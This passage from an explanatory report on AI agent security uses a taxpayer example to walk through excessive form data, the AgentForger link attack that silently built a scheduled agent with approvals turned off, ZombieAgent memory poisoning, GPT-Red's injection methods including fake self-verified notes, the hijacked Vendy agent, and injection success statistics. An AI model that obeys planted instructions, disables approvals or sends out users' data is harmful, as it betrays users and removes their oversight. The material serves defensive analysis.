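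Suppose the woman with $61,200 in wages asks her agent to estimate her refund. The agent finds a free online calculator whose form marks the Social Security number field as required.

The agent could test the field by considering whether a different value would change the estimate. A different wage, filing status or number of children would change it, but different digits in her Social Security number would not. Some tax credits depend on whether a person has a valid number, but a yes-or-no question would be enough for that. The number is therefore excessive for an estimate, even though she will need it to file the return.

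The "required" mark is poor evidence because the website's owner chooses which fields to mark, and the mark shows only that the page will reject the form without the number. In GapLeak, Cheong and colleagues could define excessive data because they had built an honest version of each form and could see what it required. An agent on a real website has no honest version to compare with.

The agent can still look for more evidence at little risk by leaving the field blank to see whether the estimate appears anyway, finding another calculator that does not ask for the number, or asking the user. It should not make up a number to get past the form. A Social Security number always has nine digits, so it is the kind of predictable value that models in GapLeak tended to invent. An invented number might also belong to a real person.

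The submission check from GapLeak would probably let her real number through, because it exempts required fields and this field is marked as required. Even if the field were optional, the check would test only whether the value comes from materials the user provided, so the number would pass if those included a W-2 that shows it in full. The check was designed to catch data from the wrong source, but the problem here is the purpose the data is used for.

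In some cases the agent cannot tell whether the number is excessive from the form alone:

- **The user's request is ambiguous.** If she asks "How much is my refund?", she may mean a return that she has already filed. The IRS needs her number to look that up.
- **The page has more than one purpose.** The website might use the number to retrieve last year's return or to start a new one. These are real uses, but she may want only an estimate.
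- **The page is a copy.** A genuine filing service has good reason to ask for the number. On a LoginTrap-style copy of that service, the question would be just as reasonable, but the answer would go to a thief.

A check on individual fields can also miss the number. If the calculator offers to read her wages from a photograph of her W-2, the agent might upload the whole form, including the number, without filling in a field for it.

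The safest approach is to keep the number from the agent until she is ready to file. She could mask it on the W-2 before uploading it, or the surrounding software could remove it from everything the model receives. The agent could then enter her wages and withholding but would have no real number to disclose. If the calculator didn't work without one, the agent should stop and tell her why. Cheong's tests would score that as a failed task because a required field was empty. Developers who judge an agent only by how many forms it completes would therefore penalize it for making the right decision.

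## How the AgentForger link used permissions a victim had already granted

Masking the Social Security number on a W-2 does little good if the agent can also open a mailbox that holds last year's return. Agents usually reach a mailbox through a connector, which the user approves once and may then forget. In July 2026, Zenity disclosed AgentForger, an attack in which clicking one ChatGPT link created a new agent and gave it the connectors the victim had already approved.

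### How a connector gets access

Most connectors use OAuth, a standard that lets one service use a person's account on another without receiving their password. Suppose the woman with the W-2 wants ChatGPT to find tax documents in her Gmail. ChatGPT sends her browser to Google, where she logs in and sees a consent screen listing the permissions ChatGPT is requesting. If she approves, Google issues a token, a string of characters that ChatGPT sends with each later request to show that it has her permission.

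Each token has scopes, which are named permissions such as reading email or sending it. Google rejects any request outside those scopes, regardless of the model's output. But a scope usually covers one kind of action across a whole account, so permission to read email includes her doctor's messages as well as those from her employer's payroll service. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions concerns that traditional scopes are too coarse. It points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets an app request more specific permissions, such as access to a single file.

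The user may have little control over the scopes. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, a user connecting Google apps can choose which apps to include but must grant every permission ChatGPT requests for each one. If the Gmail connector requests permission to read and send email, the user can't approve only reading.

An access token often expires within an hour or so, but the provider can also issue a refresh token, which the app exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user for consent again. The connection may then last until the user or the provider cancels the permission. OpenAI's instructions explain how to disconnect an account but give no expiry date for a connection.

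### Reading, writing and asking first

Read permission lets an agent see data, and write permission lets it send, edit or delete things. ChatGPT has a separate setting for whether it must ask the user before it uses a permission. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists choices ranging from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", with options in between that let ChatGPT read data or take low-risk actions without asking. Changing this setting does not revoke any access.

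Suppose she lets ChatGPT read and send email but chooses "Always ask". Google would accept an email from ChatGPT at any time, and only ChatGPT's own software would hold the message until she approved it. If an attacker switched the setting to "Allow all actions", the next email would go out without her approval. Google would still accept it, because the token's scopes would not have changed.

### What happened after the click

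AgentForger exploited Workspace Agents, a ChatGPT feature for organisations. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* explains that employees can build agents that use email, chat and cloud storage and can run on a schedule while the employee is away. An employee normally tells a conversational builder what agent she wants, reviews the result, connects any tools, chooses which actions need approval, tests the agent and publishes it.

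Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* describes how a link could do all of this for the employee. The builder accepted an opening instruction as part of its web address. When the page loaded, the builder automatically submitted the instruction in her logged-in session, rather than leaving it in the message box for her to read.

In Zenity's demonstration, the builder then created an agent and attached connectors that the employee had authorised during earlier work. ChatGPT already had permission to use those accounts, so no consent screen appeared. By default, an agent must get approval before it writes anything, but OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* notes that the agent's author can change this. In this case the attacker was in effect the author, and the builder changed the approval setting for Outlook to "Never ask".

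The builder published the agent and started a preview, which ran on the employee's real accounts. The builder also set up a way for the attacker to keep giving the agent instructions. At each scheduled run, the agent checked the employee's mailbox for new emails from the attacker, carried out the instructions in them and emailed back the results.

According to Zenity Labs' own report, the builder created several hourly schedules and offset them so that one started every five minutes, which would be 288 runs a day. This explains why The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports a check every five minutes, while others describe an hourly schedule. The agent checked the employee's inbox, not the attacker's as The Decoder writes, so this version of the attack depended on her email connector.

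In one run described in Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2*, the agent used this access to search Google Drive, SharePoint and Outlook together and found a board presentation and a list of employees with their pay. It also found passwords in Slack and sent colleagues a link to a fake login page through the employee's Teams account. The employee received no sign of any of this. At an accounting firm, the same connectors might give the agent access to the W-2s and bank details of hundreds of clients.

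### What AgentForger adds to cross-site request forgery

Zenity Labs classifies AgentForger as cross-site request forgery, an older attack on websites. When someone logs in to her bank, the site gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to later requests to show she is logged in. If she then visits an attacker's page, that page may be able to make her browser send the bank a request to change her contact address. The browser attaches the cookie, so the bank treats the request as hers. The browser is a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare.

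Websites often protect their forms with a secret value that an attacker's page cannot read or supply. This would probably not have stopped AgentForger, because the genuine ChatGPT page submitted the text and could have supplied the value. The page should have submitted the text only after the employee had read it and pressed a button. Checking the web address before clicking would not have helped her much either, since the link did lead to ChatGPT.

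A classic forged request performs one action that the attacker has worked out in advance, and the attacker usually can't see the site's reply. With AgentForger, that action created an agent that could accept new orders for weeks and email back what it found. The attacker also didn't need to know the technical format of a request to change an approval setting or add a schedule, because the builder worked out the steps from a description in ordinary English.

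This prompt injection is also unusual because the software presented the attacker's text as the user's own request, so training the model to obey only its user would not have helped.

The attack worked only if the employee had access to Workspace Agents, had already authorised at least one connector and clicked the link while logged in to ChatGPT. The woman preparing her own return with a personal ChatGPT account would therefore not have been exposed, but an accountant whose firm used Workspace Agents could have been.

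Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), which announced the attack on 23 July, OpenAI removed the part of the web address that had carried the instruction. Zenity has also written that there is no evidence that anyone has used the attack in the wild. Zenity has little commercial reason to understate the threat, though OpenAI would have better records of whether anyone used the attack.

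The fix dealt with one of the two causes Zenity Labs identified. The other was that the builder accepted instructions to switch off an agent's approvals in the same conversation that described the agent. Zenity does not report a change to this, so text that reached the builder by another route might still switch them off. It would be safer if the employee had to change approval settings herself, on a screen the builder could not operate.

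### ZombieAgent and ChatGPT's memory

A single exposure to planted instructions can also have a lasting effect through an assistant's memory. *ZombieAgent*, a report by another security company, Radware, describes an attack in which the user shares a file that contains such instructions with ChatGPT. They lead ChatGPT to save two rules in Memory, the feature that stores information about a user between chats. Under the first rule, ChatGPT reads a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sends a message, and follows the instructions in that email. Under the second, ChatGPT saves any sensitive information the user shares.

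The rules still applied when she opened a new chat, so she had to share the file only once. The attacker could change the instructions later by sending another email. Unlike the agent in AgentForger, ZombieAgent did nothing while the user was away, because only a message from her could trigger a theft.

OpenAI had tried to separate Memory from connectors by blocking ChatGPT from using Memory in a chat where it had already used a connector. This should have stopped a malicious email from planting a rule. But Radware found that ChatGPT could still read Memory first and then use a connector, and an attacker could still plant the rule through a file that the user shared directly.

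An attacker can cause harm by planting false memories, even without stealing data. Radware changed a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading health advice. A false memory about a taxpayer's dependants or refund account might similarly end up in next year's return, though Radware did not test this.

Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025, OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, and Radware (2026) announced it on 8 January. Its report does not explain what OpenAI changed, so it is hard to judge whether the fix would stop other ways of planting a memory.

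### A connector approved in March still works in November

Suppose an accountant connects her email and cloud storage to ChatGPT on 1 March to collect clients' documents, and files the last return on 15 April. She needs the connectors for 45 days. If she never disconnects them, by 15 November they will have stayed available for 214 days after she last needed them. Before the fix, an AgentForger link she clicked in November would have worked as well as one she clicked in March.

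By November, most refunds have arrived, so an attacker can no longer redirect them. But a client's Social Security number and the income figure on this year's return would still help a thief file a false return in her name in January.

She could have limited the connectors in three ways. The table assumes that software outside the agent's control enforces each limit.

| Limit | Effect on AgentForger | Effect on ZombieAgent | Cost to the user |
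|---|---|---|---|
| **Task:** read email only from known clients, employers and brokers, and send none | Blocks the attacker's emailed orders and the emailed results | Blocks the attacker's email, but ChatGPT still saves the rules | She must predict who will send documents, and the agent misses a form from anyone else |
| **Time:** all access ends on 15 April | Leaves no connector to take over after that date, but gives no protection before it | Cuts off the attacker's email after that date, but the rules stay in Memory | She must reconnect next year, or sooner if a client needs an amended return |
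| **Folder:** read one folder of tax documents, with no access to email | Blocks the emailed orders and results, but the agent can still read everything in the folder | Blocks the attacker's email, but ChatGPT still saves the rules | She must move each document into the folder herself |

These limits would not have stopped the link from creating an agent or the file from planting its rules in Memory, but they reduce what an attacker gains afterwards. For tax work, a folder limit combined with an end date seems the best choice, because the documents are few and the deadline is known in advance. A task limit suits work that follows a fixed pattern, but people often receive tax forms from unexpected senders.

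It also matters who sets the limit. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes constraints that can restrict an agent to reading one Google Doc or to emailing addresses at one company, which is close to the task and folder limits in the table. But the person building the agent adds these constraints, and in AgentForger the attacker controlled the building and could leave them out. A limit in the token itself, or one that only the organisation's administrator can change, would have applied to the forged agent too.

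Narrow access can also save users trouble. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a user complains about having to approve every small update ChatGPT makes to his project notes in Notion. He asks for permission that covers only selected pages or lasts for 30 minutes. This is one person's request, but it suggests that some users would accept tighter limits in exchange for fewer interruptions.

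Once the returns are filed, the accountant should disconnect the accounts, because switching them to "Always ask" would leave the access in place. OpenAI says disconnecting one account does not affect other accounts or connections managed by her firm's administrator. She should also look for agents and schedules she doesn't recognise.

Disconnecting an account does not delete saved memories either, so users need to check Memory separately. Before OpenAI's fix, a ZombieAgent rule could not have reached the attacker's email while Gmail was disconnected, but it could have started working again when the user reconnected Gmail the next March.

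### What NIST has proposed for agents' access

In February 2026, NIST began asking how existing identity standards should apply to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible project in which access systems would be able to tell an agent from a person, link each agent to the user who delegated authority to it, and record its actions. NIST also asks in the draft how to give an agent only the privileges it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. The accountant would have the same difficulty in choosing a task limit.

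The draft focuses on agents used inside organisations, though individuals' agents may be covered in later work. NIST acknowledged in August that consumer agents are a harder problem, partly because people give them their own passwords. A website may then be unable to distinguish the agent from its user. NIST thinks people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

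On 27 October, NIST published ten principles for both settings, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. An agent should have its own identity, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Organisations should also keep what an agent is allowed to do separate from what it decides to try. NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not yet meet every principle. In mid-November, the project was still collecting comments, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page from the NIST centre that runs it. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which U.S. federal agencies now use in place of "AI".)

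NIST and two security agencies also issued guidance in October on handling incidents in which agents go beyond their instructions, mainly during training and testing. But according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance's definition of such an incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because an adversary instructed the agent to take them.

Some of NIST's proposals would have helped more than others against AgentForger and ZombieAgent. In August, NIST recommended Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a secret key so that a thief who copies the token can't use it. But neither attack needed to steal tokens, because ChatGPT held them legitimately and used them on the attacker's behalf.

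Temporary access would have protected anyone whose connectors had already expired. Separating permissions from the agent's decisions would have addressed AgentForger more directly, if it stopped the builder from turning off approvals by itself.

Linking every agent to the person who launched it could even have misled investigators. The forged agent started in the employee's own session, so an accurate record would have listed her as its creator. To clear her, investigators would also have needed evidence that the first instruction came from a link. Booth and colleagues propose tracking where an agent's prompts and data come from, which could provide it.

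## How often injection succeeds in tests of GPT-6 Sol and other models

Training a model to obey only its user can help when planted text arrives in an email, a PDF or a web page, though it could not have stopped AgentForger. Developers test how much this training helps by planting instructions in test tasks and measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

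GPT-6 Sol, which paying ChatGPT subscribers received in October 2026, has a reported success rate for indirect injection of 2.87%, or about one attempt in 35. A taxpayer with one hostile document would probably avoid a successful injection, but a company that prepares thousands of returns could not count on avoiding one. Both conclusions depend on what OpenAI counted as an attempt and on how many attempts a real agent faces.

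### OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is the system card, or safety test report, for the two models that ChatGPT adopted on 7 October, and it has a section on prompt injection. The scores below come from 鲍's article about the card on a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. The article gives the share of attacks that each model resisted, and the table shows the remainder. The GPT-5.6 figures, which OpenAI added to an earlier card on 3 August, come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

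| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | not reported | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not reported | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21% | 4.20% |

In the direct tests, a user's message tries to override higher-ranking instructions. People preparing their own returns have little reason to attack their own agent, so the indirect tests, in which the attack comes through outside material, matter more here. GPT-6 Sol failed the indirect tests about 290 times as often as the direct ones.

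Comparing the August and October results suggests that Sol improved by about a quarter and that Luna, which free users get, became over 40% worse. Either Luna did get worse or OpenAI changed the test, and if it changed the test, Sol's improvement is uncertain too. The sourcing also calls for caution, because Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, repeats the indirect scores but credits them to a blog's analysis of the card. GPT-6 Sol is no longer OpenAI's newest model, since OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

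Results can depend heavily on which attacks a test uses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update of 6 August, reports tests of a newer version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT. In one test, which placed known attacks in the output of connectors, the model scored 1.000, meaning that it resisted essentially all of them. Three days earlier, OpenAI had reported a 3.77% failure rate for the version released in July. The two versions differ, but the difference in attacks probably explains most of the gap. GPT-5.3 Instant, a much older model, had already scored 0.998 on the known attacks, so that test can no longer show which of two good models is better.

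How often injection succeeds also depends on the attacker's goal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes four tests of a single model, which resisted 99.5% of artificially generated attacks on web pages that it read as text and 95% of attacks that human testers had devised for its visual browser. Resistance fell to 78% for attacks meant to steal data already in the prompt, such as a Social Security number from a W-2, and to 67% when the agent would have had to fetch the data, for example from a mailbox. OpenAI's older Operator agent, running on the o3 model, had done slightly better against both kinds of theft. These percentages are too old to apply to current agents, but they show that resistance to one kind of attack can be far below the average. The press accounts of GPT-6 do not give a rate for theft of private data, which a taxpayer would want to know.

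### What OpenAI counts as an attempt

The attacks on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 came from GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models and does not release. In OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attack success rate is the average over all of GPT-Red's attempts in test environments held back from its training. GPT-Red revises each attack after observing the response, so the average includes its weaker early attempts as well as the improved versions.

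The average attack success rate can therefore be low even when breaches are frequent. If GPT-Red made 35 attempts in each of 100 environments and succeeded once in each, the rate would be only 2.9%. The rate would be about the same if every attempt succeeded in three environments and none succeeded in the other 97. OpenAI's post does not give the share of environments in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed at least once.

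OpenAI does report success rates for attacks on an older model, GPT-5.1. It rebuilt the scenarios from a public prompt injection contest, which differed from those used to train GPT-Red, and compared GPT-Red with human testers. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, and the humans found one in 13%. OpenAI's post does not report how many attempts each side made, so part of the difference may come from GPT-Red making more attempts rather than better ones.

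### How developers train a model to resist

Developers use exercises to teach a model that instructions in a document rank below their own and the user's. In a typical exercise, the model gets a task and material containing a planted command, and it earns a reward for completing the task without obeying the command. Humans write these exercises slowly, and a model soon learns to resist the wording they use.

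GPT-Red generates prompt injection attacks automatically. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models improve against each other. In each simulated task, GPT-Red controls one piece of material, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file. It earns a reward for causing a failure, while the defenders earn one for both resisting the attack and finishing the original task. The defenders must do both because a model that refused to use any documents would avoid every hijack but could not fill in a tax return. OpenAI reports finding no loss of ordinary ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals in its tests.

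By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. One technique, which an early version of GPT-Red discovered, imitates the notes a model writes to itself while working through a problem, so that the model treats a false statement as something it has already checked. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that one of the researchers compared this to telling someone that 1+1=3 and that they have verified it. The technique succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI counts it as a direct attack, but the idea would be worrying in a tax document, because an agent might accept a false account number as one it had already checked against the user's bank records.

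A model trained against GPT-Red will naturally do well against it. Testing the model in environments held back from training shows that it did not merely memorise its training tasks, but the attacker is still the same, and one with a different style might find failures that GPT-Red misses. Based on their own early experiments, researchers at the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, recommend that NIST and other testers keep adapting their attacks, since a system that withstands known attacks may have other weaknesses.

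GPT-Red has also attacked a live product, an AI agent called Vendy that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red first tried its attacks on a simulated copy whose actions it could observe. It then used them on the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. Vendy cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

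Criminals could test attacks on a consumer tax agent in the same way. For the price of a subscription, an attacker could upload different versions of a false brokerage statement to his own account and watch what the agent did with the refund details. He would then send the victim only the version that worked, so even a single attempt against her agent could have a far higher chance of success than the 2.87% average.

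Switching to another model may not protect her either. NIST analysed a contest run with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, and found that attacks developed against the more resistant models were especially likely to work on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. Products such as Perplexity's Computer divide their work among several companies' models, so an attacker who beats the strongest one may have a good chance against the rest.

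### Results for Claude and Gemini

Anthropic tests its models in a browser, which is closer to filling in forms than the mixture of tools and files in OpenAI's tests. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that 3.70% of attacks on Claude Opus 5 worked in Anthropic's test when the product's safeguards were off. With the safeguards on, no attack worked in any of 129 scenarios. The safeguards include probes that look for injections in what Claude reads and a separate classifier that reviews risky actions before Claude takes them. Opus 5 dates from the summer of 2026 and has since been succeeded by Opus 5.5.

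The 3.70% is probably a share of attempts, not scenarios, because 3.70% of 129 scenarios would be 4.8. The share of scenarios with at least one successful attack could therefore have been higher. The zero result does not rule out occasional failures. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, a true failure rate of 2.3% would still produce no failures about one time in 20.

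When VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents in June 2026, it found injection results for four kinds of agent work from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and none for Google's Gemini 3 models. An independent tracker that Gray Swan launched in December covers Google's newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's models did almost as well. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, failed 94.3% of the time.

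| Model and test | Source of the attacks | What the percentage counts | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect test | GPT-Red methods | Probably single attempts | Not reported | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's browser test | Not reported | Probably single attempts | Off | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's browser test | Not reported | Scenarios | On | 0 of 129 |
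| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | A set of 1,130 attacks | Success within 15 attempts | Not reported | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | The same set | Success within 15 attempts | Not reported | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan tracker | Not reported | Success within 15 attacks | Not reported | 2.3% |

The rates in the last column can't be used to rank the models because they come from different tests. GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% is close to Opus 5's 3.70%, but GPT-Red might have succeeded far more or far less often in Anthropic's browser test. Gemini's 2.3% is the success rate after up to 15 attacks, which is a much better score than 2.3% for a single attempt would be. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* describes GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of about 3.8% as similar to the results for Claude Opus 4.5, which came from Gray Swan's attacks rather than GPT-Red's.

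The two Gray Swan benchmark results are the fairest comparison in the table because both models faced the same 1,130 attacks in the same 28 scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Opus 5. The ratio might differ for tax forms, since the benchmark covers coding, software tools and graphical interfaces. The comparison also excludes both companies' newest models.

Testing a product with its safeguards in place is more realistic, but injection may still succeed often. In July 2025, CAISI's experts attacked the released version of ChatGPT agent with its protections on. They combined two conventional software flaws with a hijack of the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. That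 product is old, but a test of the model alone would have missed the software flaws. Cross gives a newer example from May 2026, when Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents. Prompt injection could make the toolkit run unauthorised code because of how it turned a model's output into actions.

### What 20 attempts add up to

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For GPT-6 Sol, p is 0.0287, which gives a chance of about 44% after 20 attempts, just over 50% after 24, and about 95% after 100.

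In practice, we can learn a good deal about the next injection attempt from one that failed, because a model may be weak in some situations and strong in others. The attempts are therefore not independent. Test results for Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, show how real results differ from what independence would predict.

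| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

Assuming that attempts are independent predicts the success rate fairly well for ten attempts and badly for 100. All three measurements are close to what we would expect if Opus 4.5 never failed in 37% of the situations tested and failed on 7.5% of attempts in the rest. The chance of at least one success would then be 4.7% with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with 100. Other explanations could fit three numbers equally well, but the pattern suggests that Opus 4.5 resisted injection in some situations however often the attackers tried.

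If GPT-6 Sol's failures followed the same pattern, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time instead of 44%, and at least one of 100 attempts about 62% of the time instead of 95%. In the most extreme case, the model would always fail in 2.87% of situations and never in the others, so an attacker would gain nothing by retrying in the same situation. The 44% is therefore close to the highest success rate an attacker could expect from 20 attempts of the same average quality. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt could exceed it, because later attempts would be better than average.

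Opus 5's results on the Gray Swan benchmark show how much a lower success rate for single attempts helps when attackers can try repeatedly. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and attackers had at least one success in 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with the roughly 3% expected if the attempts were independent.

### How many attacks an agent meets

TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages do not measure the probability of a breach in a real product. That probability also depends on how often an agent encounters hostile text, and most web pages contain none. In the crawl described earlier, Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 124,000.

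An agent that opened 1,000 random pages from that crawl would have about a 0.8% chance of encountering a planted instruction. If 2.87% of those instructions worked, the chance of a hijack would be about 1 in 4,300. This probably overstates the risk of serious harm, because hardly any of the planted instructions sought secrets, and few of the people who wrote them are likely to have refined their wording as persistently as GPT-Red does.

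Random web pages are a poor model of a taxpayer's inbox, however. Suppose a thief emails a false brokerage statement to 10,000 people and 1% of them upload it to an agent. At a success rate of 2.87%, each of those 100 people has a 97% chance of escaping, but the thief can expect about three hijacks. If the attempts are independent, he has a 95% chance of at least one. If each hijack redirected a $3,000 refund, he would collect around $8,600 on average for the cost of sending the emails.

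His messages would probably be very similar, so the attempts would not be independent. The same wording might fail for all 100 people or get him dozens of refunds. The average loss could be the same as with independent attempts, but losses that arrive together are harder for a company to absorb.

A successful injection can also lead to further attempts. Cross describes an October report by Adversa AI on tests by OpenAI's red team, in which planted text made agents copy the injection into email replies, files and Slack posts while they pursued the attacker's goal. The tests used simulated tools, so they are evidence that injections can spread this way, but not that this is happening in practice. At an accounting firm, an injection in one client's PDF could spread through a shared folder to an agent working on another client's return.

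Attackers are also changing their methods. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned at the launch of its tracker that they now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. Gray Swan sells security testing, but its warning is consistent with OpenAI's experience. As OpenAI expanded GPT-Red's training, it found new threats that could break its existing models.

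### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is a separate program that looks for signs of an attack. OpenAI added automated monitors and filters to ChatGPT agent in 2025 and designed them for quick updates when it learned of new attacks. The probes and the classifier in Anthropic's product are detectors too. Detectors can catch an attack that the main model misses, but they can also block legitimate material.

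False alarms are a serious problem when attacks are rare. At the rate of planted text found in the crawl, a detector that caught every planted instruction but wrongly flagged 1% of clean pages would flag about 1,240 clean pages for every page with planted text. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would still leave about 12 false alarms for each correct one, and the planted text it caught might be a harmless bot trap. A user who saw so many warnings would soon learn to dismiss them.

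Detectors are more useful where attacks are more common or where there is less to check. Tax documents that arrive unexpectedly by email deserve more suspicion than random web pages, so a larger share of the alarms would be real. A classifier that reviews only risky actions, as Anthropic's does, also has fewer chances to raise a false alarm than one that reads every page. An agent may read hundreds of pages for one return but should need to enter the refund account only once. But the classifier must recognise the action as risky, and it may miss a bank account number typed into a draft because that is an ordinary part of preparing a return.

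The Space Lab does not report how often Anthropic's safeguards stopped legitimate work, and a safeguard that blocked every action would also have scored zero in the 129 scenarios. Detectors that look for hostile commands would have trouble with the ordinary-looking requests in LoginTrap and GapLeak.

The main model can also raise false alarms. According to 鲍, OpenAI noticed that its models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and sometimes mistake obstacles in a test for prompt injection. OpenAI was discussing tests of whether models respect warnings and restrictions, not its injection tests. But a tax agent with the same tendency might dismiss a genuine warning from the IRS website that a form has changed, and keep following the old rules.

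### Whether falling rates are enough

David C argued in a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, because a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. Testing cannot prove him wrong, because no test covers every possible wording, and a model that resisted a million attacks might still fail on the next one.

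Willison, who had lost hope of a reliable fix in 2022, has since seen encouraging evidence. In a public challenge, people emailed an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, though Google suspended the agent's account because of the volume of email. If the attempts were independent, this result would suggest a success rate below about 0.05%. Willison thinks AI companies' training seems to make these attacks much harder.

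The agent in the challenge was easier to defend than one that prepares tax returns, however. It had standing rules never to reveal credentials, run commands or send data elsewhere on the basis of an email. A tax agent cannot ignore its documents, because it must use figures from them to fill in a form that goes to someone else. The people who emailed the agent may also have been less skilled or less motivated than thieves seeking refunds.

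Falling rates may suffice, supporters of this view can argue, even if the rate never reaches zero. People already use email and bank cards despite some fraud, and human accountants make mistakes too. If one return in 1,000 included a hostile document, 2.87% of those documents worked and each success cost $3,000, the average loss would be about nine cents per return. A company could insure its customers against that loss for much less than the time an agent saves is worth. At a success rate of 0.05%, the average loss would be about 0.15 cents.

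This calculation works for refunds because lost money can be replaced. It is less convincing for Social Security numbers, because a company cannot take back a stolen one. Willison still advises against production systems in which prompt injection could cause irreversible damage. His advice would allow an agent to draft a return with figures that a person will check, but not to file the return or send private documents, however good its test scores were.

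Much of the disagreement is therefore about what an agent can do after a failure, which the percentages do not measure. David C recommends limiting this with ordinary software, which developers can do while they keep improving the model. The two sides disagree more sharply about whether a low enough failure rate could justify removing some limits, such as the requirement that users approve their returns before an agent files them.

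Tests by independent attackers could narrow this disagreement. The attackers would need weeks to study a complete product, including its safeguards, and the freedom to change their methods after each failure. They would report the share of tasks in which they eventually succeeded, with separate figures for stolen data, changed account numbers and false entries. If that share stayed close to zero as they spent more time and money, the case for relying on low rates would be much stronger. If it kept rising, as it did for Opus 4.5 between ten and 100 attempts, a low rate for a single attempt would offer little reassurance about a determined thief.

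Companies would also need to report how often attacks succeed against real users and how many users each attack affects. A success rate of one in a million would be acceptable for many purposes if the failures were scattered, but much less so if a single PDF could redirect the refund of every customer who uploaded it before the developer noticed.

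## A same-origin policy for agents, which limits where data can go

When an injection succeeds, the damage depends partly on where the agent can send the data it holds. Browser designers faced a similar problem with scripts, the small programs that web pages run on a visitor's computer. Their solution, the same-origin policy, stops a script on one website from reading data on another. An agent can carry data between two websites without breaking this policy, so researchers and companies have proposed new rules for agents.

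### The bank and the hostile site

The woman with $61,200 in wages has her bank's website open in one browser tab and opens a hostile website in another. A script on the hostile page tries to read her balance from the bank's page. The browser compares the two pages' origins, meaning the scheme, host and port in their web addresses, and blocks the script because they differ. Even two pages from one company have different origins if one address uses https and the other http, or if only one begins with "www".

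The policy lets the woman copy her interest from the bank's page and paste it into a tax site, because that is her own decision. An agent can similarly read the bank's page, keep the figures in its prompt, and type them into any page it opens later. The browser doesn't block this because no script has read another site's data.

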